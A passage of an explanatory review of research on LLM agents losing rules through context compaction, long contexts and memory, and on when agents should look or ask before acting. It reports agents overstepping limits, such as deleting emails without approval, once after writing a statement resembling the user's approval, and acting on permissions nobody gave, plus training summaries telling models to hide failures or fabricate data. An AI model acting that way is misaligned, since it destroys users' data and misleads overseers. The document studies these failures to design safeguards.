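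Chen used language models to judge which rules had survived, and these judges were less consistent than those in the work by Wang and colleagues. Pairs of judges agreed in 62% to 83% of cases. For the 81 episodes, Chen took a majority vote of three judges, but one of them labelled every rule as lost, so a rule counted as surviving only if both of the others labelled it as surviving. This may have made retention look worse than it was.

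Chen's test gives stronger evidence because it manipulated the summary directly. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule that was visible in an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. When Chen gave it a summary without the rule, it broke the rule in 60% of cases. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the rate returned to zero, so the missing rule caused the violations in this test.

Chen also had three models act on one another's summaries, using the five rules that an organisation might set for itself. With summaries by GLM-5.1, the three agents broke the rule in 7% to 13% of cases, compared with 47% to 60% for summaries by Claude and 33% to 93% for those by DeepSeek. GLM-5.1 had looked like the safest agent mainly because it wrote better summaries. When it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rule in 53% of cases. Chen goes a little too far in concluding that the failure comes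 from the model writing the summary and not from the agent. Given DeepSeek's summaries, Claude broke the rule about a third as often as DeepSeek did, although these figures are imprecise because each combination had only 15 episodes.

The effect also depended heavily on the kind of rule. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for organisational rules, such as spending limits or a ban on emails in languages other than English, but by only 6 points for general safety rules, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Compactors may well have lost the safety rules just as often, but models usually refuse requests to break them without being told to. "Do not delete until I confirm" belongs with the organisational rules, because deleting an old folder is normally helpful and nothing in a model's training would make it wait for this particular user.

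These results may overstate the violation rate in real harnesses, because Chen required very short summaries. In one test, 88% of rules survived a 300-word limit, and violations occurred in 7% of cases. With the tightest limit, 15 words, 23% of rules survived and violations occurred in 28% of cases, close to the main result of 30%. The summaries that Wang and colleagues collected ran to several hundred tokens, which is nearer to the 300-word limit, though they covered much longer histories. Longer sessions could still raise the rate, as Chen reports that violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction.

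Chen then tested the compaction tools in some widely used agent frameworks, with 20 episodes for each combination. DeepSeek broke the rule in 65% of episodes with a summarising component in LangGraph and in 95% with LangMem, a memory library from the same company. GLM-5.1 broke it in 70% of episodes with LangMem, though it had never done so after summarising its own history in the main experiment. In Microsoft's AutoGen, a component that keeps only recent messages always removed the rule, and DeepSeek broke it every time. These tests show that the failure isn't limited to Chen's own harness, but the samples are too small to compare products. Chen also found that outsiders who can influence what an agent reads can make the agent more likely to lose a rule.

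Salle and colleagues' results are less alarming for cases where nobody sets up a situation that tests a rule. On ProgramBench, they checked whether the agent broke each rule between one compaction and the next. They excluded runs in which the agent broke a rule before the first compaction, to avoid blaming a summary for earlier behaviour. The agent broke 23 of the 3,940 rules that the summary omitted (0.6%) and 3 of the 1,040 that it kept (0.3%). In the real coding sessions, among requirements that became relevant again, the agent violated 7 of the 24 that the summary dropped and 26 of the 137 that it kept.

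Agents were more likely to break dropped rules in both settings, but violations were so few that chance could explain either difference. These results don't contradict Chen's. A coding agent can go through many compactions without any reason to use the internet, so o is small and the overall rate stays low whatever the summary omits. The storage agent would be more likely to break its rule about confirmation, since it has an occasion to do so each time it finds a folder to delete.

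Agents also break rules for reasons other than compaction. Of the ProgramBench runs with the two OpenAI models, 21 contained a violation, and in 15 of these the first violation came after a summary had omitted the relevant rule. But those models omitted most of the rules at nearly every compaction, so most violations would have followed an omission whatever their cause. For Claude Opus 4.6, 10 of the 12 runs with violations had their first one before any compaction, when the agent's prompt still contained all three rules in full. These first violations typically came within the first 30 or so of about 1,400 steps.

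## Would a longer context window solve the problem?

An agent can break a standing rule because the rule is no longer in the prompt, or because the model does not follow a rule that is there. A longer context window helps with the first cause, since the harness can wait longer before compacting. It does not help with the second and might make it worse.

Reports of broken rules often don't establish the cause. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a catalogue of failures by coding agents, includes a case in which an agent changed core configuration files after its user told it "Do NOT modify any existing code". The system then failed to boot. Without the agent's prompt from that step, there is no way to tell whether it still contained the instruction.

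### Keeping the whole history

Wang and colleagues also gave gpt-oss-120b the full history of about 100,000 tokens in their tests of planted rules, with the rule still in the first message. The table shows how often the model complied. In the first three rows, the model chose between two responses, and the summaries came from OpenClaw's prompt. In the last row, which covers six rules, the model wrote its own replies and tool calls.

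| Test | No rule given | Rule in full history | After compaction | Rule restated after compaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 46% | 65% | 61% | 98% |
| Research | 49% | 71% | 56% | 96% |
| Chat | 51% | 59% | 51% | 95% |
| Tool use, own replies | 28% | 73% | 32% | 99.7% |

In the first row, avoiding compaction would have raised compliance by only four points, while repeating the rule raised it by 37. The rule had lost most of its influence even though its text was intact. In the last row, a longer window would have helped much more, since compliance was more than twice as high with the full history as after compaction. A gap remains even if every unclear reply is counted in the least favorable way (63% against 41%).

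Two smaller models made almost no use of a rule in a long history. Qwen3-30B-A3B complied 44.5% of the time without the rule and 45.7% with it, and Gemma-4-E4B complied 37.9% of the time without it and 39.3% with it. Both complied more often when they worked from a summary (59.8% for Qwen and 45.8% for Gemma), although fewer than a fifth of the summaries still contained the rule.

These histories filled about 80% of gpt-oss-120b's context window, and a model built for a million tokens may more easily handle 100,000. The rules also had little to do with the surrounding work. In the inbox experiment, where the rule concerned the task itself, gpt-oss-120b read about 100,000 tokens of email without deleting anything.

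### A restated rule that still failed

The inbox experiment also shows that repeating a rule does not always make an agent follow it. Wang and colleagues continued each session from the same summary and mailbox, but added the user's rule to the first message after compaction. The agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, compared with 30 without the reminder. In one of those 13 sessions, it wrote a statement resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool in the same step, and eventually deleted eight emails.

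The user had approved none of these deletions, even though the rule was in the prompt. The reminder did not correct the summary, which might have described the job as deleting emails. Compaction had also removed the agent's record of suggesting deletions and then waiting for approval, and that record may have helped it keep waiting. The sessions could also run until the history passed 100,000 tokens again, so the reminder could have been far back in the context by the time the agent acted.

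### Prohibitions and requirements

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) studied rules that stayed in the prompt throughout. In each of 4,416 trials, a model investigated a simulated server fault. At the second turn it read a policy file with eight rules about the form of its responses. Three were requirements, such as including the incident number, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points or the word "however". A script kept asking the model to continue until turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, when it asked for a detailed report. A program then checked the report against all eight rules. Gamage tested 12 models from eight providers, usually with 30 trials for each combination of model, depth and condition.

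There were three conditions, or arms:

- In arm A, the model had three tools for its investigation.
- In arm B, the prompt also contained definitions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all.
- In arm C, the 20 extra definitions were at least as long but described only neutral monitoring probes.

If length alone causes failures, B and C should both do worse than A. If the content of the definitions causes them, only B should do worse than A.

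The main reported result, a fall in compliance with prohibitions from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, covers only the prohibition on bullet points and one model, Mistral Large 3, in arm A. Averaged over all five prohibitions, that model's compliance fell from 95% to 80%. Compliance with requirements was reported as staying at 100%, but across all three requirements the model's compliance went from 100% to 98%.

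Gamage recorded results for each rule in only four models. The table averages the published rates over all six depths and over arms A and B, except for the last column, which uses arm A.

| Model | Requirements broken | Prohibitions broken | No bullet points: turn 5, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 2% | 17% | 73%, 20% |
| Nemotron 120B | 17% | 11% | 77%, 63% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 23% | 17% | 60%, 10% |
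| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | under 1% | 100%, 100% |

Gamage reports that each of the first three models broke prohibitions more often than requirements, and that the difference was statistically significant. The published rates support that only for Mistral. Nemotron and Qwen broke requirements more often. Most of Qwen's failures came from two rules, the ban on bullet points and a requirement to end each response with a fixed tag, which it met in fewer than half of trials at every depth. The particular rule seems to matter more than whether it is a prohibition or a requirement.

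### Does dilution explain the decline?

Gamage's explanation is dilution of attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. The weights add up to 1, so every added token competes with the rule. In simplified form, if the rule's score exceeds that of each of n other tokens by m, its share of the attention is

e^m / (e^m + n)

With m = 8, the rule's share of attention is 0.53 among 2,600 tokens, 0.08 among 35,000 and 0.003 among a million. A model can keep the share constant from 2,600 tokens to a million by raising the rule's score by only about 6. Whether models do this has to be measured, and Gamage could not see the attention weights of the models tested.

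Gamage tested the effect of length directly in Arm C, but only on two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and neither has results for individual rules. The cloud tools raised the share of trials with at least one broken rule by 13 percentage points in Gemini and 7 in Llama, though the rise in Llama could be due to chance. The neutral definitions in Arm C accounted for 38% of the rise in Gemini and none of it in Llama, which counts against explaining the rise by the number of tokens.

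Mistral's results don't fit well either. Averaged over the six depths, it obeyed the ban on bullet points in 41% of trials in arm A and 39% in arm B, so 10,000 extra tokens made almost no difference. Its compliance fell as the conversation went on, which suggests another cause. A model that uses bullet points at turn 6 will see them in its history at turn 16 and may copy them. Copying also helps a model keep producing required outputs, because each correct response is an example for the next. A later abstract of *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist* uses this self-reinforcement to help explain why requirements persist, but still attributes the decline of prohibitions to competition for attention.

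Gamage found that, across all the models, the number of tokens predicted failures and the number of turns did not, which supports dilution. But the trials with more tokens were often the ones with the cloud tools, so this analysis can't fully separate the effect of length from that of content. A better test, which Gamage leaves for future work, would give a model a long history in which all its earlier responses obey the rules. Gamage also claims that repeating the rules soon enough restores compliance, but did not test this in any of the three arms.

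Whatever the cause, the prompts never grew much beyond 35,000 tokens. Mistral had plenty of unused room when it broke the rule.

### Length, rule or model

Chen's agents, by contrast, never broke a rule that was visible in the full history. A larger run with five models and 270 episodes also had no violations, which puts the true rate below about 1.4%.

Prompt length alone can't explain the difference. At turn 5 in arm A, Gamage's prompts averaged about 2,600 tokens, less than half the 5,900 in Chen's test of GLM-5.1 with an uncompressed history, yet Mistral used bullet points in 27% of reports.

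The kind of rule probably explains part of the difference between Chen's and Gamage's results. Chen's agent makes one decision, on a request that directly conflicts with the rule. Gamage's ban on bullet points applies to every line of a long report, so a model with a 1% chance of breaking it on each of 30 lines would break it in about 26% of reports. Chen's rules are therefore closer than Gamage's to "do not delete until I confirm". Gamage argues that formatting rules have the same structure as security rules, but concedes that nobody has shown that compliance with the two declines at the same rate.

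Models also differ a great deal. On Gamage's script, GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule in every trial, and Gemma 4 broke almost none. Kimi K2.5, which was tested in both experiments, never broke Chen's rules when they were visible. In arm A of Gamage's experiment, it broke a rule in at most 3% of trials up to turn 16, but in 17% at turn 20 and 20% at turn 25. So length, or something that grows with it, seems to matter for that model. Separating the three factors would require testing the same model on one of Chen's rules at 5,900, 100,000 and 500,000 tokens, with and without earlier lapses in the history.

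### Other evidence from long prompts

Compaction can't remove a model's training to refuse some harmful requests, but refusal rates change with the length of the prompt. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmful and harmless tasks and added padding, usually after the task and often made of random tokens. With 200,000 tokens of padding, GPT-4.1-nano refused about 40% of harmful tasks, up from about 5%. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell, from about 80% to 10% according to the abstract but by half according to the main text.

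Grok refused less often in this test but did not become more dangerous, because it could no longer do the tasks. Its score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, a tenth of its advertised window. GPT-4.1-nano, with a window of a million tokens, dropped from 80% to 40%. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost only about 10 points. Random tokens are a harsher test than a real history, and coherent text hurt GPT-4.1-nano's performance less. But the two models with the longest windows did worse when the padding came after the task than when it came before, and that is the order in an agent's session, where the user's terms come first and everything else follows.

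Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025), in *Context Rot*, a report from the database company Chroma, tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Newer models may do better. Testing at the full length of current windows is expensive. Wang and colleagues spent about $800 on GPT-5.4-mini at 220,000 tokens, then ruled out testing models with million-token windows because of the price. OpenAI's service had also rejected their inputs of about 300,000 tokens, although the documented limit is 400,000.

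Rules can also accumulate over a longer session. *Constraint Decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) reports, according to Chen's summary, that coding agents broke more structural rules as requirements accumulated. Some decline follows from arithmetic alone, since an agent with an independent 98% chance of following each of 20 rules has only a 67% chance of following them all.

### What more room buys

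The clear benefit of a longer window is fewer compactions. Suppose a session produces two million tokens of history and each summary takes 3,000. A harness that compacts at 100,000 tokens would compact 20 times, and one that compacts at 800,000 would do so twice. With the longer window, many tasks would finish before the first compaction.

In sessions that do fill the longer window, each compaction has more to condense. In Wang and colleagues' best case with openly available models, retention fell from about 90% at 10,000 tokens to 36% at 100,000. If retention instead fell from 90% at 100,000 tokens to 36% at 800,000, and each compaction were an independent risk, a rule would survive 20 compactions at 100,000 tokens with probability 0.9²⁰, or 0.12, and two at 800,000 tokens with probability 0.36², or 0.13. The longer window would then make almost no difference. Nobody has measured retention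 at 800,000 tokens in these experiments, so the real figures could favor either harness.

A longer window also keeps old observations in the prompt after the world has changed. In the earlier example of an empty folder that changes about once every 100 hours, a listing has a 79% chance of still being right after a day. If that listing is still in the prompt, the agent may never list the folder again, whereas a harness with a short window might have cleared it and made the agent do so.

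A longer context window does not help if the agent never observed the fact it needs. The storage agent could keep every listing from a month of work and still not know that the payroll program reads the "backup" folder. To prevent that deletion, either the agent has to look further or ask, or a check that does not depend on the model's attention has to stop the command.

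## How else do an agent's notes mislead it?

The text that remains after a rule is dropped can also do harm, because the agent relies on its notes as a record of what happened. Suppose the storage agent's notes contain the line "Ana approved deleting the archive folder". The line would look the same if Ana had never approved the deletion, if she had approved it and then changed her mind, if someone else had claimed that she approved it, or if the agent had guessed so from a friendly reply.

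### Permissions nobody gave

In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) measured how often agents write summaries containing permissions or restrictions that contradict the record. The agents edited customer records, published reports or changed code in simulated systems. For each task, a hidden ledger listed which actions needed no approval, which needed a named person's approval and which were forbidden. Partway through, the harness prompted the model for a summary, discarded the history and had the same model continue from the summary.

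A program flagged suspicious sentences, and two copies of Claude Opus 5.5 then read the summaries that contained them. In one set of 2,138 summaries, both copies found an unsupported restriction in 1.2% of those by Qwen3-8B and 2.4% of those by gpt-oss-20b. Unsupported permissions were rarer, at 0.1% and 1.3%. The true rates are probably higher, because Claude read only flagged summaries and two people who checked a sample found more cases than Claude did.

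In one task, a character named Ben Mehta approved renaming a folder, then withdrew his approval two steps later. The summary included the approval but not the withdrawal. The agent renamed the folder in two of the four runs that continued from that summary.

To test whether such sentences cause unauthorised actions, Chu restored each environment to the moment of compaction and ran the agent again with neutral filler in place of the false permission. Over two sets of 15 summaries, unauthorised actions fell from 24 of 120 runs to 7. Replacing other sentences did not reduce them (25 of 120), and agents with the full history took no unauthorised actions. In a later set the drop was smaller, from 17 of 48 runs to 11. The size of the effect is uncertain because Chu decided to pool the first two sets after seeing the results, and all the improvement came from gpt-oss-20b on four task templates.

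For gpt-oss-20b, 14 of 1,094 summaries contained a false permission, and the agent acted without authority in about a fifth of the runs that started from one of those summaries. That works out to roughly one unauthorized action per 400 compactions. Each task included a tempting forbidden action, so the rate in ordinary work could be lower.

Invented restrictions are less dangerous, since an agent that believes it needs approval will usually ask for it. Their effect was also harder to establish. In the main test, which Chu planned in advance, replacing the restriction with filler reduced the number of runs in which the agent asked for confirmation only from 126 of 148 to 119, which could be chance. The drop was larger in a follow-up, but the result of a third test could again have been chance.

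One likely reason is that most of these restrictions came from a misread refusal. In one case, an agent's request to publish named the target as "release notes for version 4.2" instead of "release-notes". The system rejected the request, and the rejection was recorded in the summary as a need for approval. The agent still doesn't know the correct target after that sentence is deleted. When Chu wrote the true permission into the summary, including the target, requests fell to 43 of 148 runs.

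Other restrictions began as guesses. The system prompt contained the sentence "Some actions need approval." In 46 of 64 cases from the development tasks, the agent's earlier reasoning had linked the restricted action with approval, and the summary then stated the guess as a requirement. Chu replaced the sentence with "Only actions that the rules or the user's request say need approval require it." On tasks not used in development, the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and agents still asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before. The new sentence was true in every task, but in a company with unwritten approval requirements, it could stop an agent from asking when it should.

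Two larger models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B, invented restrictions and permissions at broadly similar rates. Their 12 false permissions led to no unauthorised actions, but 11 came from one task on which gpt-oss-20b seldom acted either. According to Chu, OpenAI also found that some summaries from training runs contained instructions to hide failures or make up missing data. It flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's.

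### Claims that lose their source

Many agents keep a memory between sessions. A model condenses the history into short entries, a step called consolidation. An entry can be accurate and still mislead the agent about what it may do. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The user lives in Seattle". The agent may update the user's profile if the user said this, but should not if a third party reported it, and the entry may be identical in both cases.

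The researchers built 350 pairs of histories, mostly from customer-service sessions. In each pair, the user states a claim in one history, while in the other the same claim comes only from a tool's result or the assistant's own suggestion. They tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions, five adapted from products such as Mem0 and LangMem, with seven models each. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one claim the user hadn't endorsed was saved in a form that implied more authority than its source had. In the remaining combination, the memory writer left out all 350 of these claims.

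The figure of 48 out of 49 is less informative than it sounds, because one failure in 350 was enough to count. On average, the memory writers omitted 74% of the unendorsed claims, kept 8% with their limits intact and kept 18% with too much authority. So about two-thirds of the claims they kept had lost their limits. Some models had low failure rates mainly because they omitted so many claims. When Zhan and colleagues told the memory writers to keep the claim, the failure rate rose from 22% to 56%. When they also told them to preserve the speaker, the uncertainty and any endorsement, the rate fell to 10%, and the memory writers kept almost as many claims.

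They then gave each model a prepared memory entry and a request that depended on it. The table shows how often the models acted on the claim when its source did not permit this and when it did.

| Memory entry | Acted without permission | Acted with permission |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim with a general warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Claim with its source described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
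| Claim with a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Claim with its source in words and a correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

With the claim alone, the models couldn't tell the two cases apart. The general warning made them act less often in both, so it reduced one kind of error only by increasing the other. The models separated the cases much better with the label than with a description in words.

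Zhan and colleagues tested a system that labels memory entries automatically. A model picks the message that best supports each entry, and a fixed rule labels the entry according to whether the user, the assistant or a tool produced that message. When Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote the memories and acted on them, the labels reduced unauthorised actions from 59 of 350 cases to none, while authorised actions barely changed (139 and 140).

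*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes a way for harnesses to record what passes in and out of an agent's memory. It cites the 48 of 49 result together with the finding that labels eliminated unauthorised actions, but the labelling finding comes from one pipeline, not from all 49 combinations. In the prepared test, GPT-5.4 mini still acted without permission in 33% of cases when the bare claim had a correct label, so labels in the prompt don't reliably prevent unauthorised actions in every model. Labels also can't restore a claim that the memory writer omitted.

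### Facts that have expired

A claim with a reliable source can still go out of date. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) simulated an agent that chose tools for 160 tasks, during which the tool that worked changed without notice. A version with append-only memory, which never removes an entry, did well while its entries were correct. After a full reversal in which tool worked, it succeeded in 21% of tasks, compared with 31% for an agent with no memory.

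According to Zhou and colleagues, memory does more harm than good when ξη > b, where ξ is the chance that the agent retrieves an outdated entry, η is the chance that it then follows that entry, and b is the benefit from entries that are still correct. If the agent has a 60% chance of retrieving an outdated entry and a 50% chance of then following it, the correct entries would have to raise the success rate by more than 30 percentage points to compensate.

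A memory that replaced old entries with new ones also scored 21%. It recorded only successes, so when an agent followed the outdated entry and failed, the agent had nothing new to record. Following the entry made the agent miss the observation that would have corrected it.

TEPA, the remedy they propose, gives each entry a key that identifies its subject and counts the observations that support it, s, and those that contradict it, f. It estimates the entry's reliability as

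q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

It revokes the entry if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if there are at least three recent outcomes under that key and fewer than 34% were successes. For long-established entries, the second test matters more, because an entry with 20 supporting observations would need 49 contradictions to fail the first. Revoked entries go into an archive that ordinary retrieval does not search. The agent with TEPA succeeded in 95% of tasks after the reversal, and without revocation its success rate was back at 21%.

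That test used no language model. A fixed program chose the actions, and the researchers defined the keys. Keys are much harder to define for loosely worded notes. In a separate test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered questions about facts that had changed. It got 89% right with TEPA and 58% with an append-only memory, but replacing each old fact also gave 89%. When questions required combining several facts, it got only 4% right with TEPA. In a test on changing user preferences, the best version of TEPA did no better overall than having no memory.

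Revocation can also fail when an old statement reappears. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) tested 130 cases in which a memory system read an old value, then its replacement, then the old value again, as might happen when an agent reopens an old document. With no rule to prevent it, the system led to the outdated answer 88.5% of the time. A rule that a replaced value can't become current again just because it reappears cut this to 0.8%, but the same rule gives the wrong answer when a fact has actually changed back. Suppose the storage agent rereads a March email that releases a folder for deletion, but the legal team claimed the folder in May. The old email should change nothing, whereas a new message from the legal team releasing the folder should. To tell the two apart, the agent's memory has to record who made each statement and when.

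Having a model clean up the memory is also risky. *StaleBench* (2026) tests a method in which a model decides whether to keep, rewrite or delete the five stored facts closest to each new statement. The model deleted facts that the statement did not affect, and for 13% of the facts tested, no version appeared in the search results afterwards.

### Guesses stored as facts

Suppose the storage agent is 85% sure that the "backup" folder is a spare copy. Deleting it gains 10 if the agent is right and loses 100 if it is wrong, so the expected value is −6.5 and the agent leaves the folder alone. If its notes then record only "backup folder: spare copy", the agent will value the deletion at +10 in a later step. The note may well be correct, but it omits the uncertainty that made the agent hold back.

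Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, point out that such an entry can keep itself from being corrected. An online service times out several times, and the agent records that it has failed. The agent then avoids the service and never learns that the problem was a temporary limit on requests. Their system, BeliefMem, stores several possible conclusions about the same thing, each with a confidence p. When a new observation supports a conclusion with strength Δ, a number between 0 and 1, the confidence becomes

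p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ)

up to a maximum of 0.99. Two observations of strength 0.7 give a confidence of 0.91. If an observation supports a competing conclusion, the confidence in the old one drops to 0.25, but the entry stays. On retrieval, the agent sees the competing conclusions with their confidence.

Liao and colleagues tested this on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. They scored answers from 0 to 100 using F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. With GPT-4o, BeliefMem averaged 42.9 and Mem0, the next best system, averaged 39.7. BeliefMem's largest gain over Mem0 was on questions about the timing of events (50.8 against 44.6). With GPT-4o-mini, BeliefMem beat Mem0's published results by only 1.4 points.

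They also used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation in which an agent does household chores. BeliefMem completed 59.9% of tasks using half of the stored experience and 58.7% using all of it. The best competing system completed 54.0%, and an agent without memory completed 22.4%. When the researchers planted false conclusions in the memory, BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many as a version that stored single conclusions.

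Removing the belief-based storage cut the LoCoMo score with GPT-4o-mini from 42.4 to 22.6. The loss of the probabilities likely explains only part of that drop, because Mem0 also stores single conclusions and scored far above 22.6. Neither test measured whether an agent that records its doubts avoids irreversible mistakes.

BeliefMem's confidence values also differ from the beliefs decision theory calls for. A language model estimates the strength of each observation, and Liao and colleagues say the stored values are not calibrated probabilities. The formula treats every observation as independent, so listing the same folder three times could raise the confidence from 0.7 to 0.973 without new evidence.

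Contradictory observations change BeliefMem's scores too much. Suppose the Tiger agent hears the tiger on the left three times and then once on the right. By Bayes' rule, it should be 97% sure that the tiger is on the left. Under BeliefMem's published rules, "left" would drop to 0.25 and "right" would enter at 0.7 or more. BeliefMem does show the agent that other explanations exist, but comparing its scores with a threshold, such as the 0.909 needed to justify a deletion, would be unwise.

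### When one agent briefs another

An agent that divides a job among other agents gives each one a briefing, which may be all that agent knows about what the user wants. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, use the term constraint drift for rules that lose their force as they pass through memory, delegation and tool use. In one of their examples, "do not delete outside auth" ("auth" is a folder of login code) becomes "clean up irrelevant files". In another, permission to inspect files becomes permission to edit the settings of a live system.

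These examples illustrate an argument and were not observed. The paper's experiment covers a different problem, the leaking of private information, using 4,979 recorded sessions. Private data appeared in 27% of final outputs and, in 69% of sessions, in messages between agents. Filtering the outputs lowered the 27% to 3% but left the 69% unchanged. Also checking every message and memory write reduced exposure through any channel to under 6%. The researchers edited recordings, so the agents could not react to missing information. The result also doesn't show how often a recipient exceeds its instructions.

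Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) tested more directly whether one model acts on another's errors. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, they had one model write the memory and another act on it. According to Chu, they found that the first model can record permission that nobody gave, and that the second model then uses it.

Chu also had Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b continue from each other's summaries, using summaries that the program had flagged for unsupported restrictions. When gpt-oss-20b continued from Qwen3-8B's summaries, it asked for confirmation in all 72 runs, but in only 58 when filler replaced the flagged sentences. When Qwen3-8B continued from gpt-oss-20b's summaries, the same replacement reduced requests from 44 of 44 runs to 31. The second model did not discard the first one's restrictions, although no reader had confirmed that these restrictions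 were false.

Longer chains of agents give errors more chances to spread. Shah and Kathrotia cite experiments in which deliberately introduced faults spread further in longer chains, and in which simply retrying repeated the same errors.

An agent's own error can also come back to it looking like confirmation. Suppose the storage agent is 85% sure that a folder is a spare copy and writes this in shared notes. A second agent repeats it in a report. If the first agent reads the report and counts it as independent evidence, its confidence rises to 97% and deleting the folder appears to be worth +6.7 instead of −6.5, even though the note and the report both rest on one folder listing. If each entry included an ID for the observation it came from, the harness could detect the repetition and count the listing only once.

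## When should an agent look or ask before it acts?

An agent can often get a missing fact before acting by inspecting its environment or asking the user. Which method works depends on what the agent doesn't know. An access log can show the storage agent that a payroll program read the "backup" folder last Friday, but only the manager can say whether to keep last year's invoices, and she may not know which programs read the folder.

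### Look first, then ask

An inspection is a read-only step, such as listing a folder, reading a log or printing the paths a deletion would remove. It doesn't interrupt anyone, so an agent should normally inspect first and ask only about what remains unclear.

An agent can also learn what it needs to ask by inspecting first. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 database questions with details missing in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, a test from the company Scale AI. The agent asked for 61% of the missing details when it could inspect the database, but 11% when it had only the written request. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" seems complete until the agent opens the database and finds no definition of "quick".

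Agents that explore first also ask fewer questions. In *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a test of coding agents, Claude Sonnet 4 read the code first and then asked an average of 4.0 questions per task. Qwen 3 Coder asked straight away and averaged 6.0 questions to get about the same amount of information, partly because it asked about details it could have found in the code.

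*Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a program that checks each command before it runs, for example by confirming that the command parses and that the tool supports every option. These checks catch malformed commands but don't show whether the intended change is right. The PocketOS agent's request to delete a volume was valid and would have passed. To judge whether a deletion is right, the agent needs a list of what the command would destroy.

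*Seeing is Believing* (Zhao, McClinton and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot planner that marks each fact, such as "this cup is empty", as known to be true, known to be false or unknown. If a plan depends on an unknown fact, the planner adds a step to find out, such as looking into the cup from above. A storage agent could similarly refuse to delete a folder until "no program reads this folder" is known to be true. The method needs no probabilities, but it assumes that observations are always correct and that facts stay true unless the robot changes them. Someone also has to list the relevant facts in advance, and the agent won't be prompted to look for anything the list omits, such as junctions.

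### Asking when confidence is low

An agent still has many doubts after it has looked, and it needs a way to decide which are serious enough to raise with the user. The simplest way is to set a confidence threshold. The model outputs a proposed action and its confidence that the action is right, and the harness sends the user a question if that confidence is below the threshold. If a right action gains 10 and a wrong one loses 100, the threshold would be at least 0.909.

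This works only if the stated confidence is calibrated, meaning that the agent is right about 90% of the time when it claims to be 90% sure. Suppose the storage agent claims 95% confidence for each of 100 folders but is right on only 80. All 100 deletions pass the threshold, gaining 800 points and losing 2,000. If the developer raises the threshold to 0.96, the agent asks about every folder. No threshold can separate the 80 correct judgments from the 20 wrong ones, because the agent gives all 100 the same confidence.

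Poor calibration can also make an agent ask too often. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used language models to plan for robots. One of its comparison methods listed possible actions, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reached a target. The robot asked for help if the list had more than one action. When sorting toy food with a target of 75%, the robot asked at 87% of steps. The researchers had to lower the target to 58% to get plans that were right 76% of the time.

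### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Ren and colleagues' own method, KnowNo, sets the threshold from cases with known answers. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that works even when the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated:

1. The model writes four possible next actions, and the harness adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability.
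2. The developer collects N cases in which the right option is known. Each case gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave the right option, so a high score means the model did badly.
3. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate ε and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off q is the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
4. In a new case, the harness keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If exactly one remains, the agent carries it out. Otherwise it asks the user.

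With 99 cases and a 10% error rate, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.8. The harness keeps options with a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives 0.70 to deleting a folder and 0.25 to archiving it, both options remain and the agent asks. If it gives 0.88 to deleting, no other option can reach 0.2, so the agent deletes the folder.

The guarantee assumes that the new case is drawn independently from the same distribution as the 99. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so there is at least a 90% chance that it is no higher than q and that the options the harness keeps include the right one. The guarantee still holds with a worse model, but the harness keeps more options and asks for help more often. In planning for a kitchen robot, Google's PaLM-2L asked for help in 67% of cases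 and OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 in 86%, and both produced the right plan about 87% of the time.

For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores the whole sequence by the lowest probability the model gave the right option at any step. In 50 runs of the food-sorting task, with a target success rate of 75%, the robot succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 38% when it never asked. But it asked at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of runs.

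A 90% guarantee covers all cases, including those where the user chose the answer, so the error rate among actions the agent takes without asking can exceed 10%. If the agent asks in 60 cases out of 100 and makes its 10 errors in the other 40, a quarter of the actions it takes without asking are wrong. The true coverage also varies with the calibration cases used to set the cut-off. With 99 cases, it has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around 90%. Ren and colleagues dealt with this variation by using 400 cases and a stricter cut-off.

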